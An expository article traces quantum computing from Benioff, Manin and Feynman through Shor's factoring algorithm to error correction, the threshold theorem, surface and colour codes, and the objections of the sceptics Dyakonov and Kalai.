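# Quantum computing from Feynman's 1982 proposal to error-corrected machines

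## What is a quantum computer, and what did its inventors want it for?

A quantum computer is a machine that stores information in quantum systems, such as single ions or small superconducting circuits, and computes by controlling their quantum states. Physicists and mathematicians proposed such machines around 1980. In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor showed that a large enough one could break widely used ciphers, and laboratories have been trying to build one ever since. Small machines now exist, and in the 2020s some of them began to correct their own errors convincingly. None has run Shor's algorithm on a number as large as those used in real ciphers. Because the theory has been clear for decades and the machine is still unfinished, the field is a natural test case for forecasting other unfinished technologies, such as artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people across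 nearly all intellectual tasks.

### Qubits, amplitudes and interference

An ordinary bit is either 0 or 1. A qubit is a two-state quantum system described by two numbers called amplitudes, one for 0 and one for 1. Amplitudes can be negative or complex, so they are not probabilities, but the squared size of the amplitude for 0 is the chance of reading 0 when someone measures the qubit, and the same goes for 1. Measurement changes the qubit so that after a reading of 0 it is in state 0, and nobody can recover its earlier amplitudes.

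A qubit is in a superposition when its amplitudes for 0 and 1 are both nonzero. A group of n qubits has one amplitude for every string of n zeros and ones, or 2ⁿ in total. Three qubits have eight amplitudes, and fifty have about a quadrillion. In most states of a group, the qubits are entangled, which means that describing each qubit separately does not fully describe the group.

Programs consist of gates, operations that change the amplitudes of one or two qubits at a time. Shor notes in *Polynomial-Time Algorithms for Prime Factorization and Discrete Logarithms on a Quantum Computer*, the full version of his 1994 paper, that the one-qubit gates and one type of two-qubit gate, the controlled NOT, are enough for any quantum computation. The controlled NOT flips the second bit only if the first is 1.

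The same paper has a small example of interference, the effect on which everything else depends. It uses a gate that turns a definite 0 into amplitudes of 1/√2 for 0 and 1/√2 for 1, and turns a definite 1 into 1/√2 for 0 and −1/√2 for 1. In both cases, measuring the result gives 0 or 1 with equal probability. Suppose instead that the input qubit already has amplitude 1/√2 for 0 and −1/√2 for 1. The two routes to a final 0 contribute +1/2 and −1/2, which cancel, while the two routes to a final 1 contribute +1/2 each and add up to 1, so the answer is always 1. If the minus sign in the input is changed to a plus, the answer is always 0, even though measuring either input directly would give 0 or 1 with equal probability. Ordinary probabilities can't cancel like this because they are never negative.

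If a qubit interacts with a stray photon or a vibrating neighbour, the surroundings pick up a trace of its state. The effect is much like an unplanned measurement, and the cancellations that occur in interference fail. This is called decoherence. Shor listed decoherence and imprecise gates as the main obstacles to building a quantum computer. He warned that both problems get worse as the machine grows, so it might be possible to build small quantum computers but not ones large enough to be useful. The eventual remedy, error correction, spreads one qubit of information over many physical qubits, the two-state systems in the hardware.

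### Why it does not try all the answers at once

Popular accounts of the machine's power often leave out interference. *David Deutsch*, a profile from BCS, Britain's professional body for computing, says a quantum computer calculates on all the inputs in the time an ordinary machine needs for one. This is partly right, because a programmer can put the input qubits into a superposition of every possible input, run the program once, and end with a state that pairs each input with its output. But a measurement returns only one of those pairs, at random, and the rest are lost. A laptop could do as well by picking one input at random and computing its output.

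David Deutsch, the Oxford physicist who introduced this "quantum parallelism", himself wrote in *Quantum theory, the Church-Turing principle and the universal quantum computer* (1985) that at most one of the results is accessible. He also proved that no way of decoding the quantum state that holds them lowers the average time needed to compute a quantity that depends on all of them. His example was a stock-market forecast that takes an ordinary computer two days, which is too late to be useful. A quantum computer finishes in one day but fails half the time, and it signals when it has failed. An investor can use the forecasts that succeed and stay out of the market on the other days, but on average the quantum computer produces no more forecasts than the ordinary one.

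A speed-up needs an arrangement of gates in which the amplitudes of wrong answers cancel and those of right answers accumulate, and people know how to find one only for problems with the right kind of structure. Blind search has very little structure. The quantum search method that Lov Grover found at Bell Labs needs about a thousand steps to find one marked item among a million, which is faster than checking them one by one but slower than the single step a machine would need if it really tried everything at once. The Caltech physicist Preskill (2021) writes in *Quantum computing 40 years later* that researchers do not expect quantum computers to find exact solutions efficiently for NP-hard optimization problems, the large family of scheduling, routing and packing problems for which nobody knows a fast method. The gain is much larger for simulating quantum systems and for factoring.

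### Benioff and Manin, 1980

Paul Benioff, a physicist at Argonne National Laboratory in the United States, was the first person to put computation and quantum mechanics together. He wanted to know whether quantum mechanics permits computation at all, not whether it could make computers faster. Ordinary computers discard information and give off heat. An isolated quantum system does neither, because its total energy stays constant and its evolution can always run backwards. Benioff wrote, in a passage that Preskill quotes, that a quantum model of computing might therefore be impossible "even in principle".

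Benioff answered the worry in *The computer as a physical system* (1980) by constructing a quantum model of a Turing machine. A Turing machine is the standard mathematical model of a computer, in which a head moves along a tape and reads and writes symbols by fixed rules. Benioff showed that for any Turing machine and any number of steps, there is a Hamiltonian (the expression that governs how a quantum system changes in time) under which a suitably prepared system passes through states that match the completion of each step in turn. A computer could therefore run as a closed quantum system, without dissipating energy.

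Benioff's machine could not do anything new, though. Deutsch pointed out that Benioff's model shows no interference at the end of any step, and that a Turing machine can simulate it perfectly. Later writers disagree about how much credit Benioff deserves. *Quantum computing at the quantum advantage threshold* (2022), a review of the field, places the origin of quantum computation elsewhere because Benioff's machine makes no use of entanglement. Shor called the work fundamental to everything that followed because it proved that quantum mechanics is at least as computationally powerful as a classical computer. Both views can be right, since Benioff left open whether a quantum computer could do more than a classical one.

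Yuri Manin, a Soviet mathematician, came to the subject through biology in the same year. In three paragraphs of the introduction to a Russian book on computability, he suggested that understanding how DNA copies itself might take a mathematical theory of "quantum automata". *Classical Computing, Quantum Computing, and Shor's Factoring Algorithm* (Manin, 1999) reprints the passage in translation. Manin argued that if a classical system has N states, its quantum version has room for about c to the power N, where c is a constant, so its behaviour may be far more complex than any classical imitation of it. He cited a 1975 article by R. P. Poplavskii, which estimated that a quantum-mechanical calculation of one methane molecule needs 10⁴² grid points, and that even a computer running close to absolute zero would use as much energy for it as humanity had produced in a century. Manin wanted the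 theory to stay abstract and not be tied to any hardware.

### Feynman's simulator

Most people treat a talk Richard Feynman gave in May 1981, at a conference on physics and computation at Endicott House in Massachusetts, as the beginning of quantum computing. In the version published the next year, *Simulating Physics with Computers*, Feynman (1982) required that the number of parts in the computer grow only in proportion to the volume of space and time it simulates, so that doubling the system would not require an exponentially larger machine.

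Simulating quantum mechanics on an ordinary computer breaks the rule. Describing R particles that can each be at any of N points requires an amplitude for every arrangement, and there are N to the power R arrangements. Ten particles and a hundred points already require 10²⁰ amplitudes. Feynman saw that the number of ordinary probabilities grows just as fast, but that this problem is easy to avoid. Instead of storing the probability of every arrangement, one can build a machine that makes random choices with the right odds, run it many times, and count the outcomes.

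Much of the talk explains why this trick fails for quantum systems. When Feynman rewrote the quantum equations to look like the equations for random choices, some of the "probabilities" came out negative, and he knew of no way to make a machine do something with a negative probability. He then showed that choosing different equations would not solve the problem. In his example, an atom emits two photons in opposite directions, and each passes through a crystal that sends it one of two ways. With the crystals set 30 degrees apart, quantum theory predicts that the photons will give the same result three quarters of the time, and experiments confirm this. Feynman counted the cases for any scheme in which each photon's result for every crystal setting is fixed from the start, as it would have to be in a classical machine whose parts affect only their neighbours. He found that the photons in such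 a scheme would give the same result at most two thirds of the time.

Feynman introduced the quantum computer itself as a side remark. He proposed building the simulator out of quantum parts, as a lattice of points that are each either occupied or empty and that act on their neighbours. These points are what we now call qubits. He believed that such a machine could imitate any quantum system, but he had no proof and was unsure whether it could imitate fermions, the class of particles that includes electrons. Seth Lloyd proved the general conjecture in 1996, according to *Quantum computing at the quantum advantage threshold*.

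Feynman wanted a tool for physics and, beyond that, a new way of thinking about quantum mechanics, which he said still made him nervous. Hayes (1995), writing in *American Scientist*, observed that he was asking what computing could contribute to quantum physics, not what quantum physics could contribute to computing. Feynman doesn't seem to have seen the machine's speed as a general discovery about computing. Preskill finds it baffling that he never mentioned the idea in his lecture course on the limits of computers.

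### Deutsch's universal machine

Deutsch supplied the general theory in 1985. He began from the Church–Turing hypothesis, the conjecture from the 1930s that a Turing machine can compute anything one would naturally regard as computable. Deutsch thought this was a claim about physics, because the laws of nature determine what a device can compute. We can do arithmetic only because those laws happen to allow machines that add. He therefore restated the hypothesis as the physical principle that a single universal machine, working by finite means, can perfectly simulate every finite physical system. He described a quantum machine that satisfies this principle. A Turing machine does not satisfy it in a classical world, because classical quantities vary continuously and a Turing machine has only a countable set of inputs.

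Deutsch's machine has a finite processor and an unlimited tape of two-state memory elements. It can do everything a Turing machine does, and it needs only eight further operations, each acting on one bit, to approximate any quantum operation on any number of bits to any desired accuracy. Deutsch argued that Feynman's simulator was not a computer in this sense, because "programming" it meant giving it new laws of motion for each problem. In Deutsch's machine the laws stay fixed and the program is part of the starting state, as in an ordinary computer.

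Deutsch also had a philosophical aim. He holds the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, on which every outcome of a measurement happens in some branch of reality, and he believed that a quantum computer would make it possible to test this by experiment. He wrote that the test would have to wait for both quantum computers and "true artificial intelligence programs". He predicted that the hardware would become possible "one day", perhaps with flux quanta, the smallest units of magnetic flux that a superconducting loop can hold, as its basic components. In his memoir *The Early Days of Quantum Computation*, Shor (2022) thinks it significant that Feynman and Deutsch both worried about the foundations of quantum theory. He suspects that physicists who had learned to ignore the theory's strangeness were less likely to look for a use for it.

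For nine years after Deutsch's paper, nobody had a practical problem on which such a machine would clearly outperform an ordinary computer. In 1993 Ethan Bernstein and Umesh Vazirani found an artificial problem on which it would. Daniel Simon found a cleaner one, detecting a hidden period in a function, but a leading computer science conference rejected his paper. Shor, who sat on the programme committee and had argued for the paper, knew of some famous problems that also involved hidden periods.

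### RSA

One of these problems, factoring large numbers, protects much of the world's communication. In RSA, a public-key cipher that Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman published in 1978, anyone can lock a message with a published key, but only the holder of a private key can unlock it. The owner picks two large primes, multiplies them to get n, and publishes n with an exponent e. The sender raises a message m to the power e and keeps the remainder on division by n. The owner recovers m the same way, using a private exponent d, which is easy to work out from the two primes. With the primes 3 and 5, n is 15, and if e is 3, d is also 3. The message 2 is sent as 2³ = 8, and the owner computes 8³ = 512, which leaves remainder 2 on division by 15. Anyone can break this toy cipher by factoring 15. In RSA-2048, a standard size, n has 2,048 bits, or about 617 decimal digits, and no known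 method on an ordinary computer comes close to factoring it. Nobody has proved that such a method cannot exist. The assumption that none does rests on centuries of failure to find one, according to the lecture notes *Shor's Quantum Factoring Algorithm*.

### Shor's algorithm, and the factors of 15

In April 1994 Shor, then at Bell Labs, found a fast quantum method for computing discrete logarithms, a related problem that also underlies several ciphers. He presented it at an internal seminar on a Tuesday and had extended it to factoring by the end of the week.

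The algorithm gets at the factors indirectly. Choose a number x that shares no factor with n, and look at the remainders when n divides x, x², x³ and so on. Sooner or later the remainder is 1, and from there the sequence repeats. The number of steps it takes is the period, r. For n = 15 and x = 7 the remainders run:

| Power a | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
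| Remainder of 7ᵃ on division by 15 | 1 | 7 | 4 | 13 | 1 | 7 | 4 | 13 | 1 |

The period is 4, so 15 divides 7⁴ − 1, which equals (7² − 1)(7² + 1), or 48 × 50. Since 15 divides the product but neither number alone, each number must share a factor with 15. Euclid's method for greatest common divisors, which is fast even on enormous numbers, gives the factors 3 from 48 and 5 from 50.

Some choices of x fail. With x = 14, the period is 2 and the two numbers are 13 and 15, which give nothing useful. In general, the method fails if r is odd or if n divides x^(r/2) + 1. Shor proves that, for an odd n with at least two different prime factors, a random x works at least half the time, so a few attempts are enough.

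None of this needs a quantum computer, and mathematicians had known the reduction since the 1970s. The hard part is finding the period r. We can read it off the table for 15, but for a 617-digit number r may itself have hundreds of digits, which makes the table far too long to compute.

The quantum part uses two registers of qubits. The first must be able to hold numbers up to a power of two between n² and 2n². For n = 15 that power is 256, so the register has eight qubits. The second holds the remainder, for which four qubits are enough. The computation then goes as follows.

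1. Put the first register into an equal superposition of every number a from 0 to 255.
2. Compute the remainder of 7ᵃ into the second register, using repeated squaring. For large n this is by far the most expensive step. Each a is now paired with its remainder, and the values of a that go with any one remainder are evenly spaced. Remainder 1, for instance, goes with 0, 4, 8 and so on up to 252, which makes 64 values. The period is present in the state as that spacing, but measuring now would only produce a random a.
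3. Apply the quantum Fourier transform to the first register. This operation spreads each a over all the numbers c from 0 to 255, with amplitudes of equal size whose phases differ. One can picture an amplitude as an arrow and its phase as the direction in which the arrow points. The arrow that runs from a to c is turned through a × c / 256 of a full circle.
4. Measure the first register.

The interference happens in step 3. Each value of c receives 64 arrows, one from each of a = 0, 4, 8 and so on. If c is 64, each arrow is turned one full circle further than the last, so they all point the same way and add up. If c is 32, each is turned half a circle further, and they cancel in pairs. If c is 1, they fan out evenly around the circle and sum to zero. The arrows cancel for every c except 0, 64, 128 and 192, and each of these comes up a quarter of the time.

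An ordinary computer then divides the result by 256. A reading of 64 gives 1/4 and a reading of 192 gives 3/4, and in both the denominator is the period. A reading of 128 gives 1/2, which suggests a period of 2. This is wrong because 7² leaves remainder 4, not 1, but doubling the guess gives the correct period of 4. A reading of 0 gives no information about the period, so the operator runs the machine again.

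Fifteen, which laboratories later chose for their first demonstrations, is an easy case because the period, 4, divides 256 exactly. Usually the peaks fall between whole numbers. Shor plots an example with period 10 in a register of the same size, where the likely readings cluster around multiples of 25.6. The ordinary computer then looks for the fraction with a small denominator closest to the reading. Making the first register larger than n² guarantees that at most one such fraction fits.

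Shor's algorithm saves work on large numbers because its step count grows only a little faster than the square of the number of digits in n. The best ordinary method, the number field sieve, takes a time of about exp(c (log n)^(1/3) (log log n)^(2/3)), which eventually exceeds any fixed power of the number of digits.

### Which year starts the clock

Shor recalls that Vazirani telephoned him the weekend after his talk, having already heard a garbled version of it, and that by August the US standards agency NIST had held a conference because of the result. Feynman had seen quantum computing as a way to simulate physics, and Deutsch had seen it as a universal machine. Now it was also a way to break codes, and this use drew many people to the field.

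In 2021 Preskill still rated simulation as the application most likely to have a broad effect on the world, and expected the damage to cryptography to be disruptive but less profound in the long run. How long the world has waited for a quantum computer therefore depends on what the computer is for. Counting to the end of 2026, it is 44 years since Feynman's talk appeared in print, 41 since Deutsch's universal machine and 32 since Shor's algorithm. Starting from the earliest date makes progress look slower than it was, because for the first dozen of those years hardly anyone was trying to build a quantum computer. Shor notes that Feynman's more detailed design of 1985 demanded a precision that made it impractical. For a codebreaking machine, 1994 is the fairer starting date, and the wait continues. In a keynote of December 2025, which the blog Quantum Frontiers published as *Quantum computing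 in the second quantum century* (2025), Preskill said that nobody could yet run the factoring or discrete-logarithm algorithms at sizes that are hard for ordinary computers.

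## Why did physicists doubt it could work, and how did error correction answer them?

Shor's algorithm assumes that gates are exact and that qubits never interact with their surroundings. Within months of its publication, physicists who worked on noise and on real apparatus argued that no machine would come close to meeting these conditions. Their arguments still hold for a quantum computer without error correction.

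### The case against, 1994 to 1996

The IBM physicist Landauer (1994), in *Zig-Zag Path to Understanding*, complained that the enthusiasts had described an ideal Hamiltonian but no apparatus, and had not asked what happens when the real Hamiltonian deviates a little from the ideal. Voltages in ordinary computers also drift, but each circuit spends energy to push them back to the nearest legal value, 0 or 1. A qubit has no nearest legal value because every pair of amplitudes is a legal state. If a gate that should turn 0 into 1 overshoots by 0.1%, nothing pushes the qubit back, and after a thousand such gates the errors add up to a whole extra flip. People in the field took Landauer seriously, and DiVincenzo and Loss (1997), in *Quantum Information is Physical*, credit him with nudging them into asking the right questions.

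William Unruh, at the University of British Columbia, calculated how the surroundings affect a quantum memory in *Maintaining coherence in Quantum Computers* (1995). He let each of L qubits interact with its own warm environment. If each qubit keeps a share J of its coherence, a superposition of all the numbers in the memory survives with probability ((1 + J)/2)^L. With J at 0.99, one qubit survives 99.5% of the time, but a thousand together survive less than 1% of the time. Repeating the program until one run stays coherent doesn't help, because the number of runs needed grows exponentially with L and cancels the quantum speed-up. Unruh also found that temperature sets a time limit beyond which better insulation gains very little, about a billionth of a second at one degree above absolute zero. To factor a 1,000-bit number within that time, the machine would have to carry out its million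 or more steps at the frequency of light.

The Paris experimenters Haroche and Raimond made a similar calculation for real hardware in *Quantum Computing: Dream or Nightmare?* (1996). They defined R as the time one qubit keeps its state divided by the time one gate takes. An error in any qubit during any gate can ruin the computation, so R has to be about as large as the number of qubits times the number of gates. They estimated that factoring a four-bit number such as 15 takes about 20,000 gates on 20 qubits, which requires an R of about 400,000. A 400-bit number requires an R of about 4 × 10¹¹. At a tenth of a millisecond per gate, the speed of their example ion trap, each qubit would have to keep its state for about a year to factor the 400-bit number.

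Faster gates would not help, they argued, because the laser that drives an ion's gate sometimes knocks the ion into a short-lived state, and a stronger laser does so more often. They calculated that R for such gates could never be much above 3 million, which is enough for the four-bit number and little else. They knew of the first proposals for error correction, which they called "watchdog" strategies, but did not believe these would work, because any lapse in monitoring would lose coherence and any imprecise step in the correction would add errors.

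Christopher Monroe and David Wineland, who had built that ion trap at NIST, replied in a letter to the same magazine, *Future of Quantum Computing Proves to Be Debatable* (1996), that the pitfalls were technical, not fundamental. Shor had told them that with error correction R might only have to reach some fixed value between 10⁴ and 10⁸, however long the computation. Their own gate had an R of about 10. Haroche and Raimond answered that they still didn't believe it, and that time would settle the question, "although it may take a decade". The question was still open when Haroche and Wineland shared the Nobel Prize in Physics in 2012.

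A theorem also seemed to rule out protecting qubits by the simplest method used for ordinary bits, which is to store three copies and take a majority vote. In 1982 William Wootters and Wojciech Zurek, and separately Dennis Dieks, proved that no machine can copy an unknown quantum state. Suppose a machine turns |0⟩ into |00⟩ and |1⟩ into |11⟩ (the brackets mark a quantum state). Quantum operations act on each part of a superposition separately, so the machine turns a qubit a|0⟩ + b|1⟩, with amplitudes a and b, into a|00⟩ + b|11⟩. Two copies of the qubit would be a²|00⟩ + ab|01⟩ + ab|10⟩ + b²|11⟩, which is a different state unless a or b is zero. So an unknown qubit cannot be backed up, and measuring the original to check for damage would destroy its amplitudes.

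### Protecting a qubit without copying or reading it

Shor in 1995 and Andrew Steane at Oxford in 1996 found a way round both obstacles. It starts from the state a|000⟩ + b|111⟩, which is the output of the failed copying machine extended to three qubits. The three qubits hold the amplitudes a and b jointly, so they are not three copies of the original. *Is Fault-Tolerant Quantum Computation Really Possible?* (2006), by the physicist Mikhail Dyakonov, a fierce critic of the field, gives one of the clearest accounts of how this protects the information.

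Suppose the second qubit flips, which gives a|010⟩ + b|101⟩. The machine checks only whether qubits 1 and 2 agree and whether qubits 2 and 3 agree, without reading any of the three individually. For the first check, it takes a spare qubit in state 0 and applies two controlled NOTs to it, one controlled by qubit 1 and one by qubit 2. If qubits 1 and 2 agree, the spare flips twice or not at all and ends at 0; if they differ, it flips once and ends at 1. The machine then measures the spare.

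| What happened | State of the three qubits | 1 and 2 agree? | 2 and 3 agree? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | a\|000⟩ + b\|111⟩ | yes | yes |
| Qubit 1 flipped | a\|100⟩ + b\|011⟩ | no | yes |
| Qubit 2 flipped | a\|010⟩ + b\|101⟩ | no | no |
| Qubit 3 flipped | a\|001⟩ + b\|110⟩ | yes | no |

In every row, both halves of the superposition give the same pair of answers. This pair, called the syndrome, therefore identifies the flipped qubit without revealing anything about a and b. The check leaves the superposition intact, and flipping that qubit again corrects the error.

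Real errors are seldom whole flips. Landauer's overshooting gate rotates the second qubit slightly, leaving the group mostly in the state a|000⟩ + b|111⟩ but with a small component, of amplitude 0.1 for example, in a|010⟩ + b|101⟩. The check forces the group into one of these two states. In 99% of cases the answers are yes and yes, and the group is back in exactly its original state. In the other 1% the answers are no and no, and the second qubit has flipped completely, which the machine can undo. Measuring the syndrome therefore lets the machine remove small errors, as restoring the voltage does in ordinary circuits. Dyakonov, who grants that this is a remarkable trick, calls it by its usual name, the "digitization of noise".

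The three-qubit code cannot detect a phase flip, which changes the sign of the amplitude for 1. This error turns the state into a|000⟩ − b|111⟩, which still passes both agreement checks. Shor's code therefore uses nine qubits in three blocks of three. Logical 0 has every block in the state |000⟩ + |111⟩, and logical 1 has every block in the state |000⟩ − |111⟩. Agreement checks inside a block find a bit flip, and comparing the signs of different blocks finds a phase flip. Any error on one qubit is a combination of four possibilities: no error, a bit flip, a phase flip, or both flips. The checks force it into one of the four. The code also handles decoherence, because its effect on a qubit is a combination of the same four, whatever trace the qubit leaves in its surroundings.

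Steane needed only seven qubits, using the Hamming code, a 1950 method for correcting errors in ordinary bits. With the qubits numbered 1 to 7, three checks test whether the number of 1s is even in each of these groups: 4, 5, 6 and 7; 2, 3, 6 and 7; and 1, 3, 5 and 7. Writing 1 for a failed check and 0 for a passed one, in that order, gives the position of the flipped qubit in binary. If the first and third checks fail, the result is 101, so qubit 5 has flipped. Checking the same groups for signs instead of values locates a phase flip.

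### The threshold theorem

All this assumes that the equipment correcting the errors makes none of its own, as Haroche and Raimond had complained. In 1996 Shor showed how to correct errors with imperfect equipment. His solution was the beginning of fault tolerance, which means computing on encoded qubits so that a few faulty parts do not spoil the result. Dyakonov lists the main precautions: the machine tests its spare qubits before they touch the data, repeats each syndrome measurement before acting on it, and arranges its gates so that one fault cannot spread into two errors in the same block. With these precautions, a block fails only if two faults coincide.

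If each component fails with probability p, and the circuit has c pairs of places where two faults together make the encoded operation fail, then that operation fails with probability about cp². This is smaller than p when p is below the threshold, 1/c. Above the threshold, encoding makes failure more likely because the extra components introduce more faults than the code removes.

Below it, several groups realised, one can repeat the trick. Build a logical qubit from seven qubits, each of which is itself a logical qubit made of seven, and so on. This is concatenation. The second level starts from an error rate of cp² instead of p, and so reaches c(cp²)², or c³p⁴. After k levels the rate is (cp) to the power 2ᵏ, divided by c. Take c = 10,000, which puts the threshold at 10⁻⁴, and compare hardware ten times better than the threshold with hardware two times worse:

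| Levels of encoding | Qubits per logical qubit | Error rate if p = 10⁻⁵ | Error rate if p = 2 × 10⁻⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 10⁻⁵ | 2 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 1 | 7 | 10⁻⁶ | 4 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 2 | 49 | 10⁻⁸ | 1.6 × 10⁻³ |
| 3 | 343 | 10⁻¹² | 2.6 × 10⁻² |

The count leaves out the spare qubits. A fourth level would lower the error rate on the good hardware to 10⁻²⁰, so seven times as many qubits would allow a computation a hundred million times longer.

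This answers the estimates of 1995 and 1996. Unruh's exponential loss is real, but coherence has to last only from one round of correction to the next, not for the whole computation. Haroche and Raimond's R has to exceed a fixed number that doesn't grow with the task. According to Preskill's keynote on Quantum Frontiers, theorists had firmly established by late 1996 that this holds if the noise is neither too strong nor too strongly correlated. But in *Quantum Computing: Pro and Con*, remarks for a panel that December, Preskill called the hardware "still in its infancy".

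The proviso about correlation is needed because two faults, each with probability p, coincide with probability p² only if they are independent. If a single event can spoil two qubits of a block with probability close to p, the encoded error rate is also close to p, and adding levels of encoding does not reduce it.

### The surface code and the price of a logical qubit

Early estimates of the threshold error rate ranged from 10⁻⁴ down to 10⁻⁶, and Dyakonov noted that ten years later hardware might still be several orders of magnitude short. Theorists closed much of the gap with the surface code, which grew out of work by Alexei Kitaev in 1997. It tolerates error rates of nearly 1% and needs gates only between neighbouring qubits on a flat grid, which suits a chip. Measuring qubits sit between the data qubits on the grid and repeatedly check groups of up to four of them. Half of the measuring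 qubits check for bit flips and half for phase flips.

A flipped data qubit trips the checks next to it. A chain of flips trips only the checks at its two ends, and a chain that runs from one edge of the grid to the opposite edge trips none, so it changes the logical qubit without anyone noticing. The length of the shortest such chain is the code distance, d. In a grid of distance 7, an ordinary computer reading the syndromes can correctly trace three flips in a line. Four flips leave the same syndrome as the three flips that would complete the chain. The computer picks the likelier explanation, three, and its repair finishes the chain. So a logical error takes (d + 1)/2 coinciding faults, and its rate is roughly

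logical error rate ≈ A × (p / p_th)^((d + 1)/2)

where p_th is the threshold and A a constant. If d rises by two, the exponent rises by one and the logical error rate falls by a factor of p_th/p. This is the suppression factor, Λ. A bigger grid helps only if Λ is above 1. Google measured a Λ of about 2 on its Willow chip in 2024, and Lavasani, Reed and colleagues (2026), in *Quantum error correction well below the color code threshold*, measured about 12 on Quantinuum's Helios machine with a related design, the colour code.

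A surface code of distance d takes d² data qubits and d² − 1 measuring qubits. Suppose that the threshold is 1%, that A is 0.1, and that a long computation can tolerate one logical error in a trillion rounds:

| Physical error rate | Λ | Distance needed | Physical qubits per logical qubit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 2 | 73 | 10,657 |
| 0.1% | 10 | 21 | 881 |
| 0.01% | 100 | 11 | 241 |

The familiar figure of about a thousand physical qubits for one good logical qubit comes from the middle row. Reducing the error rate further below the threshold still matters, because hardware at half the threshold needs twelve times as many physical qubits per logical qubit as hardware at a tenth of it. Other codes need fewer qubits than the surface code. The distance-7 colour code on Helios uses 73, while a surface code of the same distance would use 97.

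### Why T gates cost more

A computer also has to run gates on its logical qubits without decoding them. The safest way is to act on each physical qubit in a block separately, so that a fault in one doesn't spread to others in the block. Lavasani and colleagues point out that in the colour code this works for all the Clifford gates, a family that includes the controlled NOT and the gate in Shor's interference example. But an ordinary computer can efficiently simulate any circuit made only of Clifford gates. The full range of quantum computations requires one more gate, usually the T gate, which turns the phase of the amplitude for 1 by an eighth of a circle. In 2009 Bryan Eastin and Emanuel Knill proved that no error-correcting code lets a machine run a complete set of gates in this qubit-by-qubit way.

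The usual solution, which Kitaev and Sergey Bravyi worked out in 2005, is to prepare the T gate's effect on a separate logical qubit and then transfer it to the data qubit. The prepared qubit, called a magic state, is |0⟩ + ω|1⟩, leaving out a constant, where ω is a turn of an eighth of a circle. The data qubit is a|0⟩ + b|1⟩.

1. Apply a controlled NOT from the data qubit to the magic state.
2. Measure the magic state. If the result is 0, the data qubit is now a|0⟩ + ωb|1⟩, exactly what a T gate would have produced.
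3. If the result is 1, the data qubit is ωa|0⟩ + b|1⟩, with the turn on the wrong amplitude. A quarter turn on the amplitude for 1, which is a Clifford gate, puts this right.

The remaining difficulty is getting a good magic state, because a freshly made one is about as noisy as the hardware. Bravyi and Kitaev's remedy, distillation, uses Clifford gates to check fifteen noisy magic states against each other and turn them into one better state. If each input is wrong with probability p, the output is wrong with probability about 35p³, so an input error of 0.1% becomes 3.5 × 10⁻⁸. A second round, which uses 225 of the original states for each final one, lowers the error to about 10⁻²¹. Large algorithms can need billions of T gates, and designs for large machines have traditionally set aside many of their qubits as magic-state factories. This overhead has been falling, and in his keynote Preskill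 listed a more efficient scheme for such gates among the three main reasons why estimates of the machine needed for codebreaking dropped in 2025.

### Dyakonov: too many amplitudes

The threshold theorem didn't persuade Dyakonov, who in *Quantum Computing: A View from the Enemy Camp* (2001) called the required precision "absolutely unrealistic" and concluded that nobody would build a working device in the foreseeable future. His main reason has changed little since. A useful machine needs at least a thousand qubits, and therefore about 10³⁰⁰ continuously varying amplitudes, far more than there are protons in the universe. In *Prospects for quantum computing* (2014), he considers it hopeless to control so many quantities.

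The number of amplitudes is right, but nobody has to control them one by one. A thousand coins have 2¹⁰⁰⁰ joint probabilities, yet tossing them takes only a thousand tosses. Dyakonov repeated the argument in *IEEE Spectrum* in 2018. According to a reply on the blog of SIGARCH, a society of computer architects, the argument is absolutely correct for an analog machine with exponentially many parameters, but a quantum computer can have a modular digital design that deals with errors locally before they pile up. A slide by Charles Bennett, a colleague of Landauer's at IBM, makes the same point that good error correction exists for digital and quantum information but not for analog information.

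Dyakonov's 2006 paper makes more specific objections, and at least two of them are mistaken. He argued that error correction works only if the expected number of errors per round, across the whole machine, is well below one, because otherwise two errors will occur together. But two errors do harm only if they fall in the same block. With a thousand logical qubits in the three-qubit code and a flip rate of one in a thousand, about three flips occur every round, but the chance that any two share a block is about 0.3%. He also expected small unwanted components in the quantum state to grow exponentially, as they do when one tries to run a gas of colliding balls backwards. But quantum evolution is linear, and a noiseless computation leaves the distance between the actual and ideal states unchanged, as Gil Kalai, the other leading sceptic, points out himself.

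Another of his objections described a real source of error. Qubits whose two states differ in energy keep rotating even when left alone, and Dyakonov (2014) doubted that anyone could time the gates of a large machine precisely enough to account for this. A similar problem appeared on Helios, where certain syndromes came up too often in certain rounds. From the pattern, Lavasani and colleagues discovered that the machine's software was tracking the rotations inaccurately. They corrected the software but kept the earlier data, because the code had been removing the extra phase errors, so they had little effect on the logical error rate.

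Some of Dyakonov's predictions were testable. In 2006 he asked theorists for a complete list of operations that would preserve one qubit in a simulation with no ideal parts, and predicted that the simulation would fail. Steane had already simulated error correction with results that supported the threshold theorem, but Dyakonov objected that Steane had tracked the errors and not the full quantum state. Laboratories have since run the test on hardware, where every part is imperfect, and on Willow and Helios the stored qubit lasts longer as the code grows. In 2014 Dyakonov wrote that going from 5 qubits to 50 presented "hardly surmountable" difficulties. He had some evidence, since an official American roadmap had set 50 qubits as its goal for 2012 and nobody had come close, but Google had a 53-qubit chip in 2019. His broadest prediction, that there will be no useful machine in any foreseeable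 future, has no date and has not yet been refuted.

In *Happy New Year! My response to M. I. Dyakonov*, Aaronson pointed out that Dyakonov gave no general principle that would explain why large quantum computers are impossible. Kalai, a mathematician, has tried to supply one.

### Kalai: errors that strike together

The older of Kalai's two arguments challenges the proviso about correlated noise. *The Fully Depolarizing Noise Conjecture for Entangled Physical States* (Kalai, 2026) gives its current form, which holds that whenever two physical qubits are entangled, there is some chance that noise completely scrambles both at once. Kalai conjectures that this chance is about as large as the corresponding error rate of a two-qubit gate, even if the two qubits never interacted directly.

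Kalai's prediction differs from that of the standard noise model even for three qubits. If one gate acts on qubits 1 and 2, another acts on qubits 2 and 3, and qubit 2 is then measured in a suitable way, qubits 1 and 3 become entangled although no gate has joined them. If each gate scrambles its own pair with probability 0.5%, the standard model treats the faults as independent, so noise scrambles qubits 1 and 3 jointly only if both gates fail, which has probability 0.0025%. Kalai expects the probability of joint scrambling to be near 0.5%.

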